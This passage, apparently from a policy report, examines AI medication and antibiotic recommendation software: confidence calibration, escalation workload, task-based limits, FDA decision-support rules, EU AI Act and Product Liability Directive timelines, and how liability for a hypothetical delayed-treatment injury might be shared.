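Loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients. This association doesn't prove that the data problems caused the loss, but they are a practical warning sign because software can detect a missing blood test immediately, whereas outcomes took 3 to 14 days to arrive for the sepsis system and 2 to 8 weeks for a system that supported diagnosis.

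About 100 prescriptions with known results would usually be enough to check a confidence figure, for example to tell a true error rate of 10% from a stated 3%. Getting the results is harder, because a culture can supply them for many antibiotics but nothing does so for an antidepressant. The sample also has to include prescriptions that the software issued alone, because checking only escalated cases would never reveal overconfidence.

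### Too many escalations

Software can avoid overconfident errors by escalating more cases, but this takes more of the reviewers' time. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test on psychiatric cases, most models diagnosed over 60% of the cases that experts considered too incomplete to diagnose. The models that did this less often also tended to abstain more on cases with enough information, and one abstained on nearly 60% of the cases it could have diagnosed. At a 90% cut-off, Jev would have escalated 83% of the difficult published cases.

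The threshold formula treats *r* as fixed, but *r* depends on how many cases are waiting. Suppose software handles 25 prescriptions an hour and escalates 30% of them, and a pharmacist can check six an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 12 cases are waiting and a new one takes two hours. By then the right threshold has risen from 4% to about 8%. If the software keeps using 4%, it delays patients with a 5% risk who would, on average, get effective treatment sooner without review. A tired pharmacist would also catch fewer errors, which raises the threshold further. The remedy is to add reviewers or narrow the software's job, since raising the threshold only limits the harm from the backlog.

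Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, who want a pharmacist involved whenever AI starts a treatment, recognise this problem. They argue that hospitals should measure the extra work before installing the software and give reviewers protected time, and that pharmacists should have the authority to suspend the software.

### Sorting by task

Their framework sorts decisions by the type of task and drug. AI may summarise a patient's medicines, spot duplicates or draft questions. A pharmacist and a prescriber must both approve starting a treatment, changing a dose, choosing an antibiotic or stopping a drug, however confident the software is. Their review should be strictest for drugs that can do severe or irreversible harm or need close monitoring, such as blood thinners, opioids and chemotherapy. If important information is missing, such as kidney function or pregnancy, the software should ask for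 it instead of recommending a drug.

In *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization*, Rose, Clemens and colleagues (2026) go further and keep AI purely advisory. They would split a medication review into separate tasks and use fixed rules to check doses and interactions. Nobody has yet tested either framework on patients.

The main advantage of sorting by task is that an overconfident model cannot bypass it. But it is crude. In the earlier example, a compulsory one-hour review adds about half an hour to the average delay for patients whose true risk of a wrong antibiotic is 2%. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues also list insulin among the drugs that AI should not substantially change by itself. Taken literally, that would rule out automated insulin delivery, despite the good evidence for it.

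LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge the objection that narrow limits on what the software may do could make it safe without finely calibrated confidence. They reply that software prescribing alone still needs some signal, for each decision, of when to stop. Both points are right, and the two methods can be combined by setting task limits first and applying a confidence threshold only within them. Utah's acne pilot already has fixed exclusions of this kind. With this arrangement, if the software were wrongly 98% confident in a blood thinner, a pharmacist would still see the prescription before the patient took the drug, but the same mistake about a mild skin cream would not reach a pharmacist first.

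## Regulation and liability in the United States and the European Union

Hospitals and developers can choose to limit what software prescribes on its own, but the law also sets limits. Regulators decide what evidence software needs before it goes on sale, and courts decide who pays if a patient is injured.

In January 2027 a hospital installs new software that recommends antibiotics. In March a 60-year-old woman arrives with a kidney infection, feverish but stable. The software recommends ceftriaxone and the doctor accepts it. A year earlier, another hospital had grown a bacterium resistant to ceftriaxone from her urine. The software searches only its own hospital's records, and the doctor doesn't ask about past infections. The culture result arrives 60 hours later and the doctor switches to a drug that works. By then she has gone into septic shock, and her kidneys never recover.

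### When US decision support escapes regulation

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January 2026, sets out how the agency interprets that law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from tests or sensors, or patterns of repeated measurements.
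- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a healthcare professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The full text, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), includes dozens of examples. Several resemble software that chooses drugs.

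| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Does the same, but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Device, because it analyses a signal |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids from daily blood tests | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis |
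| Raises an alarm for possible sepsis | Device, because the output is specific and time-critical |
| Ranks depression treatments without supplying the full studies or showing which ones best match the patient | Device, because the doctor cannot review the basis |

The FDA considers that a list of options supports a doctor's judgment while a single specific answer directs it, so software that gives one answer fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency intends not to enforce the device rules.

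The antibiotic example fits this policy badly because doctors can often choose between several reasonable antibiotics before culture results are available. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), nevertheless lists it among functions with one clinically appropriate output. The FDA does not explain who decides that only one is appropriate, so a developer could show one drug where the doctor ought to see three and still believe that the policy covers its product.

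Time-critical software fails the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when a doctor has no time to consider other information. It previously considered urgency under the third condition, but the move changes little because software must meet all four. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". A forecast of heart problems in the next 24 hours counts, while a general estimate of future risk does not. Choosing a first antibiotic falls between the two. Software for patients in septic shock would probably be a device, but the woman was stable, so her hospital's software might not be regulated.

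### What a doctor must be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the software. The description should let a doctor judge whether the test data resemble their own patients. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data.

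In one of the FDA's examples, software that ranks cancer drugs can avoid regulation as a device if it supplies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, identifies the studies closest to the patient's case and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression software in the table counts as a device because it omits much of this information.

Flagging missing data could have helped the woman, because the doctor might have asked about other hospitals' cultures if the screen had stated that the software had not searched them. However, the legal test concerns what the developer intends to let doctors do, and doctors may not do it. In the British antibiotic experiment, clinicians seldom opened the explanations. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing, but it sets no minimum share of errors that doctors must catch.

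### Autonomous prescribing and federal law

Software that prescribes without a clinician cannot use this exemption, because it replaces the professional's judgment. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that if such a tool is a medical device, it would typically need FDA authorisation before reaching the market, even for a pilot. Authorisation could be difficult for a chatbot to obtain. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute, noted in a commentary on Utah's pilot that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI model. It argued that the device rules suit products with a finite set of tasks, whereas one language model can interpret tests, set doses and counsel patients.

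Federal drug law is a second obstacle. A prescription must come from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and Gerke thinks this probably requires a human clinician to take part. Supplying a drug without a valid prescription can count as misbranding. Misbranding can lead to civil or criminal penalties, according to University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*.

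A state might argue that because it controls licensing, it can decide who or what counts as a practitioner. Utah has not clearly done that, since it agreed not to enforce some of its rules and kept a doctor's name on each prescription. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that states govern the practice of medicine, but the FDA regulates medical devices. Utah's promise not to act against Doctronic therefore does not bind the FDA.

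A presidential order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to look for state AI rules that conflict with national policy, but it does not remove this uncertainty. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* observes that Utah's pilot fits the order's support for innovation but could still attract scrutiny if the federal government wants uniform standards.

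H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would remove the licensing obstacle by expanding the definition of a licensed practitioner, as would the earlier bill, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (AGORA, 2023). Its stated purpose is to clarify that AI can "qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs". According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, a state statute must authorise the AI to prescribe, and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised it.

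The bill was still in a House committee in July 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* suggests that the bill could displace state experiments such as Utah's. The AI would still need each state's permission, though, which a state could refuse. It is unclear whether an agreement to relax rules, like Utah's, would count as permission under a statute. The bill does not specify who pays when the AI chooses the wrong drug.

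### Malpractice and the cost of delay

In the US, the woman would sue the doctor under state malpractice law. She would have to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done in the same circumstances, and that this caused her injury. Courts usually rely on expert witnesses to establish the standard. Ceftriaxone is a common first choice for a kidney infection, so choosing it may be defensible. Her better argument is that a careful doctor would have asked about past infections and found the old culture.

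Proving that the delay caused the injury is harder. Suppose 15 of every 100 patients like her lose their kidney function with prompt effective treatment, and 25 of every 100 lose it after a 60-hour delay. The chance that the delay caused her injury is then

(25 − 15) / 25 = 40%

Courts generally require a patient to show a more than 50% chance that the delay caused the injury, which means the delay must have more than doubled the risk. If 25 patients were injured and the delay caused ten of those injuries, each patient could show only a 40% chance, so all 25 would lose in court.

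Some states allow certain patients to claim for a lost chance instead. The patient's chance of keeping her kidney function fell from 85% to 75%, so if the full damages were $1 million, she might receive $100,000. She can claim only for delay that the doctor's carelessness caused. If obtaining the old culture would have taken 12 hours, even a careful doctor would have given her ceftriaxone in the meantime, so only the remaining 48 hours of delay would count.

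The doctor's position depends on how the software's advice compares with usual practice. The table assumes that the patient comes to harm.

| Software recommends | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The usual treatment | Often defensible, unless the patient's history made it unsuitable | Needs a good reason, preferably in the record |
| An unusual treatment | Needs grounds beyond the software's advice | Usually defensible if the doctor gives standard care |

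This encourages doctors to use software to confirm what they already do and discourages them from following good advice about unusual patients, for whom standard treatment is more likely to fail.

Doctors' liability could change as software improves. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, use the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when others can reasonably expect doctors to consider a validated AI tool. They argue that this depends on whether the tool is established, accessible and part of clinical work, and on the country's law. Once that expectation is reasonable, a doctor who ignored the tool might be negligent. Most antibiotic software probably hasn't reached that point yet, because the evidence that it improves patients' health is weak.

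The woman could also sue the hospital or the developer. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, although many US doctors are not employees. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to tell doctors which records the software leaves out. She could argue that the developer's software was defective or lacked adequate warnings. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and the developer would argue that the doctor made the final decision.

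FDA regulation can make it harder to sue the developer. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, manufacturers can block many state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's strictest approval process. Decision-support software that is not regulated as a device does not get that protection.

### The same case in a European hospital

In the EU, software that its developer intends for treatment decisions about individual patients is generally a medical device, even if a doctor can review its reasoning. The risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do, and an outside body would normally need to assess software that selects antibiotics before it could be sold. In the US, the same software might be sold without anyone outside the company having checked it.

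*The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether software is classified as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. A general chatbot that its developer does not offer for medical use can therefore fall outside the device rules, even if a doctor asks it which antibiotic to give.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds duties for software that is itself a medical device and needs an outside assessment. Under Article 14, the developer must design the software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the software, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Breaking these rules can bring fines of up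 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, interpret Article 14 of the EU AI Act as ruling out full automation for risky systems. That goes further than the text, which requires oversight suited to the risk, the software's autonomy and the setting, but does not require a doctor to approve every decision in advance. An insulin controller that its wearer can monitor and switch off could comply, and perhaps so could a prescribing system whose decisions are reviewed soon afterwards. Giorgetti and colleagues are right that the article gives little detail on how to make oversight effective.

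### Oversight duties that do not apply yet

In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The current dates are:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
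| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Articles 14 and 26 would therefore not apply to the woman's treatment in March 2027. The hospital would already have to take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, but would not have to guarantee that anyone reached a particular level.

Lawmakers granted the delay partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Hospitals may also need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

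A developer that lawfully sells one copy of its software before August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Software intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if it qualifies for this exemption. The exemption gives developers a reason not to update old designs, which is a problem for antibiotic software because resistance changes over time.

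The European Commission must also decide by August 2027 where the medical device rules already protect patients well enough to replace parts of the AI Act. It can replace the developer's duties under Article 14 in this way, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called for simpler medical device rules and a change to the AI Act's list of product laws. Lawmakers have already moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act does not apply directly. If they did the same with medical devices, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer directly cover antibiotic software, and protection would depend on the device rules.

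### The new Product Liability Directive

The woman's claim against the doctor or hospital would fall under national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The new Product Liability Directive also lets her claim against the developer without proving fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the hospital had installed its copy a year earlier, the 1985 directive would generally apply, and it was less clear under that directive whether software counted as a product.

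The patient would have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered an injury and that the defect caused it. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One ineffective recommendation would not prove a defect, because careful doctors also choose ineffective antibiotics when resistance is unexpected. She could argue instead that safe software would have warned the doctor that its recommendation was not based on any cultures from other hospitals.

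The directive makes it somewhat easier for the patient to prove her claim. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the developer then has to rebut the presumption. It is uncertain whether a 40% chance that the delay caused her injury would be enough, because national law sets the standard of proof and courts have yet to apply the new rules.

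Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a doctor's decision to accept an AI recommendation does not reduce what the developer owes the patient if a software defect also caused the injury. The developer can try to recover some of the money from the hospital or doctor. It can also be liable for failing to provide a safety update within its control, so it has a reason to maintain old software even when the AI Act exempts that software. But the directive covers only injury and certain other losses, so a patient who lost 60 hours of effective treatment and then recovered fully would probably get nothing.

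### Who should bear the loss

The best argument for holding the clinician liable is that only the clinician can examine the patient, ask about her history and decline to prescribe the drug. The woman's doctor could have learned of the old infection by asking one question. A doctor who was never held liable for accepting bad advice would also have less reason to check it.

That argument assumes that the doctor had a real chance to check the software's suggestion. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys fast, accurate software, makes its doctors "controllers" and gives each of them more patients. The doctors have so little time that most accept whatever the software suggests. If a patient comes to harm, the doctor risks becoming a "liability sponge" who absorbs blame that belongs partly to the clinic and the developer.

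If one of those doctors must check 30 recommendations an hour, that leaves two minutes for each, but obtaining a culture result from another hospital takes ten. If six of the 30 patients need one, the requests alone fill the hour. Training the doctor or threatening a lawsuit would not create more time. A doctor who doesn't know that the software ignores outside cultures also has little reason to look for them. Tambone and colleagues likewise argue that oversight requires competence and independent judgment, not just a human's presence.

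The main argument for making the hospital pay is that it chose the software, connected the records, set the workload and decided how much training doctors received. It can also compare results across many patients, whereas each doctor sees only a few errors. But a hospital cannot inspect a model's inner workings or retrain it, and a small hospital may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

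The developer can correct a fault for every hospital at once, and it profits from each sale. It has less reason to spend money on testing if it does not pay for the injuries its software causes. The prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues also tended to hold organisations more responsible than individuals. The main objection to developer liability is that even good software sometimes chooses an ineffective drug. A developer that had to pay for every such choice might avoid making software for severe infections, where better advice could save the most lives. Limiting liability to defects avoids much of this problem but leaves some injured patients without compensation.

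When a doctor makes the final decision, it seems fairest for the patient to claim first from the hospital. The hospital could then recover money from the developer if the software was defective or its limits were hidden, and from the doctor only if they ignored a problem they had the time and information to notice. The injured patient would not have to work out which of the three failed. This arrangement would work only if the developer could not use its contract to avoid paying its share. When software prescribes alone, the case for claiming first from the developer is much stronger, because no clinician has had a chance to stop the drug.

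Changing who pays would not solve the problem of proving that delay caused the injury. One answer is to compensate each patient in proportion to the probability that it did. In the invented figures, each of the 25 injured patients would receive 40% of full damages, which adds up to full compensation for the ten whom the delay injured. Those ten would get too little, and the other fifteen would be paid for an injury they would have suffered anyway. But whoever was responsible would pay for the harm the delay caused, whereas under the usual US rule they would pay nothing.
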